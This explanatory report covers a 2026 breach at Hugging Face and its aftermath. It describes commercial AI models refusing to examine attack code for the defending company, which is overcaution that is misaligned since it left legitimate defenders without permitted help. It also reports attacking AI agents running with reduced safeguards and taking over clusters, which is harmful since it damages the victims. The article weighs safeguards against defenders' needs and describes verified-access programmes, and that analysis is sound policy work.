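In July 2026, safeguards meant to protect people from hacking hindered a victim, Hugging Face, when commercial models refused to examine the attack code from the break-in at the company. Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from an attacker.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had refused much of the work. The agents attacking Hugging Face, however, had been running with reduced safeguards, according to TechInformed.

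Hugging Face could opt out of Anthropic's safeguards by running GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The company said this let it finish an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the attackers' data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company. But Hugging Face had the equipment and engineers to run a large model, and a small hospital in the same position might have had neither.

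The refusals hindered the investigation, but it is less clear that they helped the attackers. By Hugging Face's account, the refusals affected the analysis of its logs, and the company had detected the break-in with a separate AI system. It did not report how much time it lost before switching models.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued after the incident that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders can't have tools refuse to examine malicious code in the middle of an incident. His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in promoting them. His co-founder Thomas Wolf called for open-weight models built for defence in the Financial Times in September, according to 鲍 in the Chinese report *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*.

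Sacks assumes that attackers can switch models as easily as Hugging Face did. Some can, but others lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves, and a refusal may stop them. Judging the safeguards fairly would require knowing both how many attacks they prevented and how many defenders they obstructed. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It advised defenders to test a model on their own machines before an attack, and the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also recommends planning for refusals.

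### Verified access for defenders

AI companies can also relax a model's safeguards for people who prove they do security work. In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding such a programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By July, Anthropic also had one, which covered certain Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had applied.

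Anthropic expanded its programme in October. Its *Cyber Verification Program* now lists three levels of access, and the lowest covers incident response and analysing malicious software. Individuals applying for it need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Approved users may still have some requests wrongly refused because Anthropic is still adjusting the safeguards.

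This would have suited the work Hugging Face was trying to do, but only if Hugging Face had applied in advance. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest level within two days, but OpenAI's agents took over several of Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours. Anyone Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, which allows a mistake to be corrected but is far too slow during an attack.

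Verified access also requires defenders to give up some privacy to avoid wrongful refusals. Anthropic generally requires them to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. Hugging Face avoided sending such data outside the company by running its own model. Strong login security is needed partly because an attacker who stole a verified user's login would gain the same freedom as the defender. Anthropic requires users to have multi-factor authentication and replace access keys at least every seven days, and it will stop allowing long-lived keys at the lowest level on 15 December.

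Large companies with security teams can meet these requirements more easily than a clinic with one general IT technician. The August open letter on cyber defence, which Hugging Face signed, asked governments to expand trusted-access programmes and help organisations like the clinic obtain defensive AI. A security firm that already has access could also analyse an attack on a clinic's behalf. Anthropic requires the firm to get separate approval to do this for customers, and aims to decide in about a week.
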